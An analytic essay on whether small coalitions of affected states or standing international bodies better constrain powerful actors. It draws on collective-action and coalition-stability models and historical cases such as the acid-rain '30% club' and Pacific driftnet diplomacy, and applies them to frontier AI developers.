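# Small coalitions of affected states and standing international bodies: which constrains powerful actors, and could either constrain frontier AI developers?

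## What is being compared, and what would count as constraint?

The International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. Less than ten months later, five Central American presidents, including Nicaragua's, signed their own peace plan, which asked outside governments to stop such aid.

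States harmed or endangered by a stronger actor can go to a standing body or form an ad hoc coalition. A standing body is a permanent international institution with fixed membership, decision-making rules and a secretariat, such as the UN, the International Monetary Fund or the World Trade Organization. An ad hoc coalition is a small group of these states that comes together at short notice for one task, outside the command of any permanent organisation. Which route has done more to restrain powerful actors is a historical question, and the historical record is also the best evidence available on the newer question of whether either could restrain the companies that build the most capable AI models. A powerful actor here is a state or company that can ignore any one of the states it harms with little consequence for itself, so a regional power can qualify as well as a superpower.

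### The two routes

Ad hoc coalitions are old, but scholars long had no common account of them, partly because the groups are informal and often short-lived. *Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* (Reykers, Karlsrud, Brosig, Hofmann, Maglia and Rieker, 2023) supplied one. It defines an ad hoc coalition as an autonomous arrangement that its members create at short notice, for a specific task, and intend to be temporary. Only the intention must be temporary, so a coalition can last for years. The Multinational Joint Task Force, in which Nigeria and its neighbours fight the Islamist group Boko Haram, has operated since 2015. It is autonomous because it operates outside the African Union's security framework, although the Union had prepared a standby force for emergencies (Brosig, *Ad Hoc Coalitions in a Changing Global Order*, 2022). Coalitions need not be military. Brosig also lists the Lima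 Group, eleven mostly South American countries that came together in 2017 to support a democratic transition in Venezuela because the continent as a whole could not agree on how to deal with President Nicolás Maduro.

Three other kinds of grouping are easy to confuse with this one. The closest is minilateralism, which means cooperation among a limited number of states instead of all of them. Patrick (2015), in *The New “New Multilateralism”*, says that the political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it. A minilateral group can last for decades. The Group of Seven rich democracies goes back to a summit at Rambouillet in 1975, and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, to 1989, so neither is ad hoc. An ad hoc coalition need not be small under the 2023 definition, though only small ones bear on what a few weak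 states can do.

The members of an alliance promise to help one another, stay neutral or consult if war breaks out, whereas the members of an ad hoc coalition are responding to a problem they already have. A caucus, such as the Group of 77 developing countries at the UN, works inside an organisation, where its members agree on how to vote and bargain. Its influence therefore depends on the organisation's rules, and it can do little where an opponent holds a veto. An ad hoc coalition avoids the veto by working outside the organisation, but its decisions do not bind anyone outside the coalition.

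A project led by Karlsrud at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) has mapped coalitions of this kind active in international conflict management since the 1950s. NUPI's article *Ad hoc coalitions are increasingly charged to tackle international crises* reports that their number rose sharply through the 1990s and peaked in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Africa has seen a marked rise since the 1990s, and the Americas have consistently had the fewest. A 2024 brief from T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised Brazil's G20 presidency, draws on the same dataset and finds that the number of coalitions has been level since the end of the 2000s, while the number of countries taking part in them has grown. The common claim that states "increasingly" turn to coalitions is therefore true of participation but doubtful of the number of coalitions. Coalitions'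 share of conflict management may still have grown, since the UN had deployed no new multidimensional peace operation since 2014.

These figures are weaker evidence about constraint than they may seem. The dataset covers peace and security, and many of its coalitions send troops or ships against insurgents, criminal gangs or threats to shipping. Few of those opponents are powerful in the sense above. The founders are not typically weak, either. Brosig finds that regional powers tend to start these coalitions and then lobby their neighbours to join, as Nigeria did against Boko Haram and France did with Task Force Takuba in the Sahel. The United States did this on a larger scale in 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement for intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the norms that the United States and its partners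 had already set, and Patrick treats the initiative as the model of a forum that a great power can shape to its own preferences. Karlsrud himself fears that solving problems outside international frameworks "probably weakens the power of small states over time". If he is right, the spread of ad hoc coalitions could harm the states that most need protection. We cannot tell from the count, because it does not separate coalitions that weak states form against a strong one from coalitions that a strong state forms for its own ends.

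The two routes also overlap in practice. Most ad hoc coalitions seek some form of approval from a regional or global organisation, as T20 Brasil notes, because, according to Brosig, a standing body can lend a political legitimacy that a small group lacks. The African Union, for example, mandated the force against Boko Haram but does not run it. *Leveraging Ad Hoc Coalitions for More Effective UN Peace Operations*, a paper by Karlsrud and Reykers for a UN review, sorts the combinations into four types. A coalition may stand alone where no regional or UN mission exists. It may go in first and hand over to the UN, as the Australian-led force INTERFET did in East Timor. It may operate alongside a UN mission, as French troops did in Mali, or it may become part of a single multilateral strategy with shared governance. These types are not fully distinct, since the paper's example of a coalition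 standing alone is the Kenyan-led security mission in Haiti, which the Security Council had authorised, and its example of full integration is the possible conversion of that same mission into a UN operation. *Integrating ad hoc coalitions in international conflict management* (2025), also by Karlsrud and Reykers, describes the UN as turning into a provider of services and says it should continue to cooperate with coalitions on logistics and accountability.

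Diplomatic efforts can also combine a coalition with an institution. A few states may draft a resolution that the institution's whole membership then adopts, or use their turn as chair to put their complaint on the agenda. In such cases, it is more useful to ask what each contributed that the other could not have, and whether the powerful actor would have behaved differently if either had been missing, than to ask which of the two constrained it.

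### Who counts as affected

An affected state bears harm or risk from an actor it does not govern. Being affected matters first because it gives the state a motive to constrain that actor. *UN Peacekeeping and Impartiality* (2025) reports that in armed conflicts, regional and ad hoc coalitions consist mostly of troops from the host country and its neighbours. Neighbours have reason to join because they cannot escape an insurgency that crosses their borders. A distant sympathiser can lose interest without being harmed, and a powerful actor that expects this can wait for it to happen.

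Harm also gives a state standing to complain, both in law and in politics. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is injured if another state breaks an obligation owed to it individually, or breaks a collective obligation in a way that "specially affects" it. Other states can still object when the duty is owed to the international community as a whole, but they can claim less for themselves, chiefly that the breach stop and not recur. In politics, a government whose citizens have been hurt is harder to dismiss as a meddler. It is also likely to hold evidence that nobody else has, such as hospital records, wreckage, or the testimony of its own officials.

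All of this weakens when the harm is a future risk that everyone shares. If a danger threatens the whole world, every state is affected, including the one that hosts its source, and "affected" no longer picks out a group with a special grievance. Each state has less motive to act because it can hope that others will. The evidence consists of forecasts, which the powerful actor can dispute with forecasts of its own. States can also form coalitions on very different criteria, as they can with climate change. The Major Economies Forum, which Patrick cites as a typical flexible grouping, brought together the seventeen largest emitters of greenhouse gases, so its members were chosen for causing the problem rather than for suffering most from it. A coalition of low-lying islands would have almost entirely different members.

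For shared risks, then, a state counts as affected mainly under the second half of the definition. It bears a risk from an actor whose conduct it cannot regulate, even if its exposure is no greater than any other state's.

Most governments are in this position towards frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some harms from these models are local and already present, like a fraud carried out in one country with a model made in another. Others, such as the loss of human control over a very capable system, would not be confined to any one country. In both cases much depends on the home state, where the company is based and whose law and protection reach it first. The home state can compel the company to hand over documents or withhold a product. It can also shield the company, for example by threatening tariffs against a country that fines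 it. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China and hosts no leading developer. Because the home state can shield the company, a middle power's dispute with a developer may become a dispute with a great power. When a developer does give way, it may be yielding to its own government.

### Degrees of constraint

"Constraint" can mean anything from a press release issued out of embarrassment to a permanent change of behaviour, so advocates of either route can usually find a sense in which it succeeded. A four-step scale makes these claims comparable. The examples in the table are invented.

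| Step | A state that tests missiles near its neighbours | A company that releases AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New words | Its foreign ministry acknowledges the neighbours' complaint for the first time | It publishes a statement recognising a risk that it had played down |
| Promise | It says that it will give notice of future tests | It undertakes to let outside experts test each model before release |
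| Changed conduct | It gives notice of the next test | It holds a model back until the experts have finished |
| Lasting change | It still gives notice years later, when nobody is pressing it | It still waits for the experts when the summit is long over and a rival has released first |

The steps rank outcomes by how much they are worth, and they need not happen in order. A government may quietly stop doing something while insisting that it never gave in, to avoid encouraging other complainants. That outcome ranks above a solemn promise that is never kept. Full constraint begins when conduct changes. Words and promises matter to the extent that they make a later change more likely, which has to be shown in each case.

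An actor can appear to take each step without being constrained. It can promise what it was already doing, or was about to do for its own reasons, and get credit for keeping its word. It can drop the practice that drew the complaint and get the same result another way. Companies, unlike states testing missiles, can also change a product in the complaining countries and carry on as before elsewhere. This divisible compliance may satisfy a coalition whose grievance is local, but it does almost nothing about a risk that would cross borders anyway.

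### Who caused the change

A change in conduct still has to be traced to the coalition. This attribution is hard because no one can observe how the same events would have gone without the coalition.

The most common mistake is to credit a coalition with a change that a great power or domestic politics caused. For example, the US House of Representatives refused President Reagan's request for more contra aid in February 1988, six months after the five presidents signed the Central American plan. The timing alone is weak evidence that the plan caused the refusal, because many in Congress had opposed the aid for years, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to the contras, had broken nine months before the presidents signed. The plan may still have mattered by giving opponents of the aid something to vote for. To find out, one has to look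 at what the decision-makers said and wrote at the time, whether the coalition's demands shaped the terms of the change, and whether similar domestic pressure had failed before the coalition existed.

The other mistake is to count only successes. A fair count would include the Lima Group, a group of neighbours that acted together against Maduro's government, which could ignore each of them alone. Maduro was still in power when Brosig wrote about the group five years after its founding. A standing body that fails tends to leave a record, such as a vetoed draft or a vote, whereas an informal group that gets nowhere may just stop meeting. Karlsrud and Reykers remark that participants in ad hoc coalitions rarely write down what they have learned. A survey of remembered cases will therefore tend to overstate how well coalitions do compared with standing bodies.

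Even with a complete list, comparing success rates would confuse the merits of each route with the difficulty of its cases, because the two routes handle different problems. Brosig argues that coalitions mostly act where standing bodies are unwilling or unable to. Their cases may therefore be harder than average, which would lower their success rate, or they may be cases in which a few states happened to want the same thing, which would raise it.

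Patrick wrote in 2015 that there was little concrete evidence that ad hoc frameworks deliver better results than formal bodies, and research has not advanced much since. In *Ad Hoc Coalitions in crises response*, Maglia, Reykers and colleagues set out to link the dataset of coalitions to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records of armed conflict because, they wrote, relatively little was known about which conflicts coalitions enter or how the fighting develops afterwards. Military coalitions are still the best-documented part of the field, with records of deployment dates and deaths. The evidence on diplomatic coalitions that try to change the behaviour of a stronger state or a company consists mainly of individual cases, so conclusions can be no more reliable than the reconstruction of each case.

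## Why might a few states manage what a large institution cannot?

Theory can show what to look for in individual cases. The theory of small groups begins with a problem faced by states that share a grievance. If a powerful neighbour stops testing missiles off a coast, every country on that coast is safer, including those that stayed silent and risked nothing. Economists call this a collective good, a benefit that no member of a group can keep from the others. Every country wants the tests to stop, but each would rather that someone else did the complaining.

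### Group size

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this problem gets worse as a group grows. A member will pay for the whole collective good if its share of the gain exceeds the total cost. For this to happen when members share the gain equally, the good's total value to the group must be more than four times its cost in a group of four, and more than 190 times its cost in a group of 190. Larger groups also have to spend more on bargaining over who pays and on running an organisation.

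Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute. In a "latent" group, nobody notices a single member's contribution, so members contribute only if someone rewards or punishes them individually. Most coalitions of affected states are probably intermediate, and Olson thought such a group might equally well succeed or fail, so his argument doesn't show that small coalitions generally work.

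The argument also applies less well to governments than to the taxpayers and union members Olson mostly had in mind. Governments watch one another, so even among 190 states the others notice when a large one does nothing. Olson himself pointed out that a group already organised for one purpose doesn't have to organise from scratch to pursue another. This gives standing bodies a further advantage, since five neighbours starting from nothing may have more to arrange than a UN committee that meets every month.

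Unequal interests make action more likely, since a member with a great deal at stake may act whatever the others do. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the member with the largest interest contributes more than its share while the others contribute little or nothing and still benefit. But if one badly harmed state contributes most of the effort in a coalition against a powerful actor, that actor may be able to end the whole effort by satisfying only that state.

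### The consensus rule

Free riding explains why members of a large body contribute too little, and the body's decision rules can also prevent it from requiring much of them. Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision, so the others have to settle for what the least willing member will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program. Adding members can lower what the least willing member will accept, but cannot raise it. When the state that the others want to constrain is itself a member, it is usually the least willing one.

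*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) examines how far this reasoning holds. It cites a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules used in practice, so members often seek consensus even where the rules allow a vote. However, a reluctant state can block an agreement only if the others need it to take part. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. Reluctant states also sometimes give way. Britain was the least ambitious member when the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s. The other governments compensated Britain's partners until Britain stood alone, and it then made concessions.

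A veto can also protect a measure once it exists. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions. Once the sanctions were in force, no single member could lift them, because lifting them required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. A standing body like the Council is slow both to impose measures and to lift them. An ad hoc coalition can make its demand within weeks, but its members can also drop it whenever they like, which matters if the aim is lasting change.

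Weak states can use the veto too. The European Union needs unanimity to adopt economic sanctions, and Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *The power of the "weak" and international organizations*, note that weaker members can therefore defend their interests or extract concessions by threatening to block a package. They call this "negative" power. A weak state can use it to stop a powerful one from acting through the organisation, but not from acting outside it.

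### Barrett's coalition model

Leaving the organisation gets rid of the veto but not of the temptation to free ride. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource in question. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through the simplest version of this kind of model. With the letters changed slightly, each of N identical countries receives

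bQ − cq²/2

where Q is the total effort of all countries and q is the country's own effort. The number b is the value to each country of one more unit of effort by anyone, and c determines how quickly the cost of effort rises.

A country outside the coalition counts only its own benefit. At effort q, one more unit brings it b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c. The coalition's k members count the benefit to all of them, which is kb per unit, so each supplies kb/c.

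Now suppose one member leaves. It cuts its own effort from kb/c to b/c, which saves it (k² − 1)/2 in units of b²/c. But total effort falls by more than this one country's cut, because the k − 1 remaining members each reduce their effort by b/c as well. The combined fall costs the leaver 2(k − 1) in the same units. Its gain from staying is therefore

2(k − 1) − (k² − 1)/2 = −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

This is positive for a coalition of two, zero for three and negative for anything larger, so no coalition of more than three countries is stable. The table gives the figures for ten countries, with effort in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c.

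| Members | Effort of each member | Total effort of all ten countries | Member's payoff if it stays | Its payoff if it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

In this model, total effort would be 10 without any coalition. Three countries can raise it to 16, and full cooperation would raise it to 100. Small coalitions are stable, but they leave most of the problem unsolved. Higher stakes do not help, because b and c drop out of the condition for staying. A graver danger increases the harm from losing the others' effort, but it increases the burden of membership in the same proportion.

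The number three depends on the strong assumptions that countries are identical and decide once, that costs rise in a particular way, and that nobody rewards members or punishes outsiders. Another assumption is that when one country leaves, the others carry on with less effort instead of reconsidering whether to cooperate at all. Real environmental agreements are much larger, with an average of 25 countries according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*.

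Harstad and Marco Battaglini offer one explanation for the gap. They assume that countries can agree on emissions but not on investment in green technology. If a member leaves, the others may sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment, because a country that has already invested can expect to be asked for deeper cuts in the next round. Lower investment would also hurt the country that left, so each member has a reason to stay. Other researchers get larger coalitions by changing the cost and benefit functions, or by letting members impose sanctions on free riders. The model that predicts coalitions of three is therefore better evidence that voluntary cooperation is fragile than that three is a natural limit.

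### Coercing an outsider

Coercing a powerful actor differs from the problem in Barrett's model, where coalition members reduce the harm by restraining themselves and an outsider is just a country that does less than it might. States that suffer from a neighbour's missile tests cannot solve the problem by testing fewer missiles of their own. They have to get the neighbour to stop, and the model does not predict how many states that takes. Free riding is still a problem, because enforcing a demand is itself a collective good, and each affected state would like the others to impose the trade ban and bear the cost.

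A simple bargaining test shows what a threat has to achieve. Suppose that a coalition threatens to restrict a company's business unless the company changes its conduct. The company complies if

p × s × V > C

where p is the chance that the coalition carries out its threat, s is the share of the company's business at risk, V is the value of that business as a whole, and C is the cost of complying. The left-hand side is the loss the company can expect if it refuses. For a frontier AI developer, s would be roughly the share of its revenue that comes from the coalition's countries.

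Suppose a company's business is worth 100, the coalition's countries account for 8% of it (s = 0.08), and the company thinks there is an even chance that they will act (p = 0.5). Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.08 × 100 = 4. The company will change its product in those countries if doing so costs 0.5 and satisfies the coalition, but it will refuse if the coalition demands a worldwide change costing 20.

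The company would still refuse the larger demand even if it were certain that the coalition would carry out its threat, because it would stand to lose only 8. The coalition would need more than 40% of the company's business at p = 0.5, and more than 20% at p = 1. This complicates Olson's argument, because a coalition small enough to organise easily may not control enough of what the target wants. The coalition's share of the business matters more than its number of members, so one large market can give it more leverage than a dozen small ones.

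The gap between 0.5 and 20 exists because compliance is divisible, meaning the company can change its conduct only in the complaining countries. A local change leaves any cross-border danger in place. It can also weaken the coalition, since members whose grievances were mainly local have less reason to keep enforcing the worldwide demand once the company has met their local demands, and both p and s then fall.

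A coalition benefits from a product that the company cannot alter country by country only if the coalition is strong enough to win a change everywhere. In the example, a company that had to change its product everywhere or not at all would not change it, and the coalition would lose even the local improvement.

The test leaves out a lot. A company may fear that giving in will invite similar demands from others, which adds to C, or that other countries will copy the restriction, which adds to s. The test also applies to states, if V includes everything they value in their relations with the coalition, such as trade, military bases or rights of passage. The numbers are then much harder to estimate. A government that believes its survival depends on defiance may also put C so high that no threat from its neighbours could exceed it.

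### Whether the members would enforce

The second condition is that each member of the coalition must gain more from enforcing the demand than it loses to retaliation. Suppose a worldwide change is worth 6 to one member, whose participation raises the chance of that change from 20% to 50%. Its expected gain from taking part is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the company's home state threatens the member with tariffs that would cost it 3, the member does better to stay out. These numbers are also invented, but the problem is general, because a member bears the retaliation itself for an action that benefits everyone.

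The two conditions are connected because a target lowers its estimate of p when it expects the members to back down. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in the earlier example, the expected loss would be only 0.4, and the company would refuse even the local change. A powerful actor can therefore defeat a demand without retaliating, as long as the members believe it would.

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) sets a similar condition for treaties. A threat to punish a country that breaks an agreement is credible only if the countries that have to carry it out could not do better, alone or together, by overlooking the offence. In Barrett's model they punish by withdrawing their own cooperation, which hurts them too, and the collective damage grows with the number of punishers. He proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the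 problem that limit can be below three or as high as 200. As many as 200 can sustain it only when the total gains from cooperation are modest.

Barrett's example of a threat that works is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade between members and non-members. Its negotiators designed those restrictions to deter free riding, but Barrett doubts that the effect could be reproduced where the payoffs are less favourable. Nearly every country has joined the protocol, so it is evidence that a large institution can meet the second condition.

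Governments in a large institution can still fear retaliation. Snidal and colleagues describe research by Julia Morse and Bridget Coggins on governments that stay away from votes in the UN General Assembly when a great power is likely to punish them for voting against it. Governments that will not risk a vote may not risk a trade war either. A small coalition can at least choose members willing to take that risk, though a powerful actor can also single them out more easily.

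### The influence of small allies

Some weak states influence a powerful one without threatening it. "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (Keohane, 1971) describes the tactics that junior allies used to influence American foreign policy. *Influencing the United States* (James, 2021) updates the argument from the allies' side and sorts their tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and bonding, which means building close political and institutional ties.

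Shapiro argues in *America's Ally Problem* that small allies can ignore American wishes and still keep American support because they lobby effectively and because the United States wants to lead and worries about its credibility. This gives them bargaining power that trade figures don't measure. Lobbying can also make it politically easier for a powerful state to comply, by giving people inside it their own reasons to want the change. Long, in *Small States, Great Power?*, calls influence through an ally "derivative" power, as distinct from intrinsic power, which comes from a state's own resources, and collective power, which it gains by joining others.

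Derivative power, the influence a state gets from its ties to a stronger one, gives a coalition limited help. An ally that refuses an American request protects its own freedom of action, which is easier than changing how the United States treats another state. States outside an alliance lack an ally's access to the powerful state's officials and legislators. An ally that joins a coalition brings that access, but it may also be the first to leave, because the powerful state has more to offer it in private.

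### The case for staying in large institutions

So far, choosing a small forum has looked like a way for weak states to escape the rules of a large one, but *The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argues that powerful states often want them to do this. The paper describes the fragmentation of international law into many narrow institutions with overlapping responsibilities as partly a strategy by which powerful states, particularly the United States, preserve their dominance. Most scholars had treated this fragmentation as an accident of history or a healthy form of competition.

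Their main argument is that weak states can trade votes only in a forum that handles many issues at once. Weak states are numerous and want different things, so they rarely agree on any single issue. Weak groups in a national legislature overcome this by trading support. One might back another's farm subsidy in return for a vote on its railway. States can't make such trades if every problem has its own treaty. This fragmentation also lets a powerful state leave one forum, or threaten to leave, when another would suit it better, whereas few will care if a weak state makes the same threat.

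Benvenisti and Downs list four strategies that produce this result: making many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones, negotiating in one-time or infrequent meetings, keeping officials and judges weak, and switching forums when one becomes too responsive to weaker states. An ad hoc coalition, with its single task and short life, is uncomfortably close to the first two.

Other research supports parts of the argument. Krisch (2013) finds that informal, minilateral decision-making brings speed and flexibility but also more hierarchy. The American preference for forums like the Proliferation Security Initiative outlasted the Bush administration. According to Patrick, the Obama administration took office committed to reforming formal institutions but expanded the use of ad hoc arrangements. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017) explains that small states tend to prefer multilateral organisations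 because these narrow the power gap, make diplomacy cheaper and constrain large states.

Some legal scholars view fragmentation more favourably. Koskenniemi and Leino point out that new institutions have used international law to advance interests that the traditional law neglected, and that conflicts between institutions reflect real political differences. Peters (2017) wants to retire the word "fragmentation" because courts and other bodies have developed techniques for coordinating the branches of international law. Her argument addresses the worry that the law will become incoherent, but it does less to answer Benvenisti and Downs, who are concerned about bargaining power. Even a coherent set of narrow treaties would leave weak states with little to trade in negotiations.

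Large institutions may also serve the powerful. *In the Shadow of Law or Power*, a 2002 study of the world trade system, calls the system's consensus rule "organized hypocrisy" and argues that the rule has survived because it gives powerful states information they use to set the agenda, while preserving the appearance of equality. Snidal and colleagues likewise see no inherent advantage for the weak in institutions, because the result depends on who uses them and how. A state that gives up a small coalition for a large institution does not necessarily gain a fairer forum.

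It also matters who forms the small group. Benvenisti and Downs mainly describe forums that powerful states create or abandon. A powerful actor cannot walk out of a coalition that excludes it, although it can still ignore the coalition. Vote trading is also most necessary where interests differ. Five countries with the same missiles landing off their coasts do not need to trade votes to agree that the tests should stop. Their argument has more force once a dispute drags on and the powerful actor starts offering each of the five something different, such as a loan or a fishing agreement. The five would then need a way to compensate one another for refusing.

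Benvenisti and Downs report that weaker states and international officials have had some success resisting fragmentation. These states and officials have arranged for the same parties to deal with one another repeatedly, strengthened tribunals and secretariats, and linked separate agreements so that coalitions can form across them. An ad hoc coalition could do much of this, but each step would make it more like a standing body.

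## Do joint statements change what powerful actors do?

A joint statement is a text that several governments issue together and that creates no legal duty. It is easy to issue, but on its own it takes nothing away from the target, so by the bargaining test it should have no direct effect. It could still work indirectly. Governments look worse if they back down from a public commitment, so the target may think they are more likely to act. A statement can also reach others with more power over the target than the signatories have, such as a large market, an ally or the target's own voters.

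### Statistics on naming and shaming

Researchers have tested public criticism most thoroughly in human rights, where they call it naming and shaming. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, used regressions to estimate how governments' conduct changed after the UN Commission on Human Rights, Amnesty International or the news media criticised them. Her study covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Some governments improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but killings, torture and political imprisonment mostly continued, and in some countries got worse. She suggests that a government can change its election rules more easily than it can control its police, and that some governments use repression to cancel the effect of their reforms.

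This does not prove that criticism causes repression, because critics single out the worst offenders, often when things are already getting worse, and a regression can only partly correct for that. But if shaming usually reduced violence substantially, a study this large should have found some sign of it.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shame*, compared tens of thousands of recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, a UN procedure in which each member state receives recommendations from the others and announces which ones it accepts. They found that governments criticise their strategic partners less harshly, but that a government is more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties. A coalition therefore gains more from signatories that are the target's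 partners, though they will be harder to recruit.

A government that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act, so Terman and Voeten's result concerns the second step of the scale, not the third. Both studies deal mainly with how governments treat their own people, so few of the criticising governments were affected states. The statistics justify low expectations of joint statements, but evidence from individual cases is needed to tell whether affected states do better.

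### Acid rain and the 30% club

In 1968 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that rain over Scandinavia was becoming more acidic and harming fish, and that much of the acid came from sulphur emitted by British and Central European industry. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) traces the diplomacy that followed. In 1979, 32 countries and the European Commission signed a convention on air pollution under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but it set no targets.

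Ten countries went further in March 1984, when they met in Ottawa and promised to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30% before 1993. They were Canada, West Germany, France, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. According to Time's *Diplomacy*, the "30% club" hoped to press other countries, principally the United States, to do the same. A US Environmental Protection Agency official said the agreement "may add some heat, but it won't add much light".

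In Europe the main target was Britain, the continent's biggest emitter. In a May briefing in Margaret Thatcher's papers, Nicholson (1984) put the club's membership at twelve and described it as a possible alternative to a draft European Community directive. The directive would have required a 60% cut from large plants by 1995. Britain declined the club's demand, the milder of the two. In July a minister told the House of Lords that the government did not consider such a precise commitment "appropriate or necessary" (Hansard, 1984).

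Britain had little to gain from joining the club, because other countries caused only about 10% of the acidity in its rain. It would mostly have been paying to protect lakes in other countries. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that ran the power stations, said a plan to cut emissions by 30% would cost £2 billion and raise the cost of electricity by a tenth. At a crucial meeting in 1984, the environment department argued for joining but lost to the Board.

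In July 1985, 21 countries turned the club's promise into a binding treaty, the Helsinki Protocol. Britain, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23% of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980, refused to sign. But in 1986 the Board announced that it would fit three British power stations with equipment to remove sulphur from their exhaust gases. In 1988 the government accepted a weaker form of the Community directive, which required Britain to cut emissions from existing plants by 20% by 1993, 40% by 1998 and 60% by 2003.

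The political scientist Marc Levy credits the protocol with the first change. He called the method "tote-board diplomacy", after the racetrack board that displays the bets. Governments keep a public score of who has promised what and who has delivered, and those that lag behind have to explain themselves at home and abroad. Wettestad quotes Levy's judgment that Britain was "highly unlikely" to have adopted its sulphur measures without the protocol, which had become a landmark in the British debate. Levy credits much of the 1988 change to German pressure within the Community.

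In *Acid Politics* (1991), Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen and Jim Skea credit the successful pressure to West Germany and the Community, not to the Scandinavians who had suffered the damage. Dates cannot settle the disagreement, because the Community had been negotiating the directive since 1984 and both kinds of pressure were present in 1986. A third possibility is that scientific evidence persuaded the Board more than either kind of pressure did. Wettestad mentions a 1986 visit to Scandinavia by the Board's Lord Marshall, and early results from Board-funded research on acidified Scandinavian waters.

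Britain's emissions are weaker evidence than its policy. By 1993 Britain had cut its sulphur emissions by 37% from the 1980 level, more than the club had asked for. But emissions had also fallen by 37% between 1970 and 1984, when industry was in recession and users were switching to natural gas. Engineers began fitting the new equipment only in the early 1990s, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the 1993 figure.

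The signatories' own success is open to similar doubt. All of them met the target, and together they cut emissions by about 48%. But public alarm about dying forests had led West Germany to adopt strict rules for its power stations in 1983, before the club existed, so it may have been promising what it was going to do anyway.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to deal with this problem using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They found that the countries that ratified the protocol cut emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect once they accounted for countries choosing whether to join. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached the opposite conclusion. She compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" twin,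 a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries chosen to match its emissions before 1980. The ratifiers' emissions were on average 23% lower than their twins' after five years and 22% lower after ten.

Isaksen measures the protocol's effect from 1980, its baseline year, because governments may have started cutting emissions in anticipation of a treaty. When she measures from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. On her figures, the whole gap had opened by 1985, when the club was about a year old and the protocol had only just been signed. Her result is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of the 1979 convention and the talks around it than for that of the Ottawa promise. She also acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more inclined to ratify.

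Neither study tests Levy's claim directly, because his claim is about Britain, which never ratified the protocol. If the protocol shamed Britain into cutting its emissions, a study that counted Britain among the non-ratifiers would underestimate the protocol's effect.

The United States never joined the protocol either. In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring large sulphur cuts, after years of complaints from Canada and north-eastern states. Six of those states had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in the same week as the Ottawa meeting.

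### Driftnets in the Pacific

The Pacific islands faced a more immediate threat. Boats from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were catching albacore tuna with nets up to 35 miles long, which also killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds. The fleet grew from 30 boats to 160 in a single season. A New Zealand government scientist estimated that it would take four times the sustainable catch. The islands had closed their waters and ports to the boats, which instead fished on the high seas and used tankers and mother ships to refuel and unload there, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Plundering the Pacific*.

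In July 1989 the South Pacific Forum, the regional organisation of the island states, Australia and New Zealand, met in Kiribati and issued the *Tarawa Declaration on Driftnet Fishing*. Its members regretted that Japan and Taiwan had failed to respond to their concerns, commended South Korea for deciding to stop, and resolved to draw up a convention banning driftnets from the region. The Forum was a standing body rather than an ad hoc coalition, but its members were a small group of affected states, and the countries they were criticising had no seat or veto.

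The declaration cannot have caused South Korea's decision, which a South Korean official had announced two weeks earlier at a conference in Fiji organised by the Forum's fisheries agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). The islands' earlier lobbying may have helped. But a 1987 American law also required the United States, which bought most of the tuna, to impose trade sanctions on the three fishing countries unless they agreed by 29 June to let it monitor their boats in the North Pacific. The newspaper reported South Korea's announcement on 27 June.

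In November, after the declaration, Japan said it would cut its South Pacific fleet from 60 boats to 20, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific* (1990). The concession was smaller than it looked, because Japan had sent only 20 boats two seasons before and, as Time noted, the cut did not affect about 450 Japanese boats in the North Pacific.

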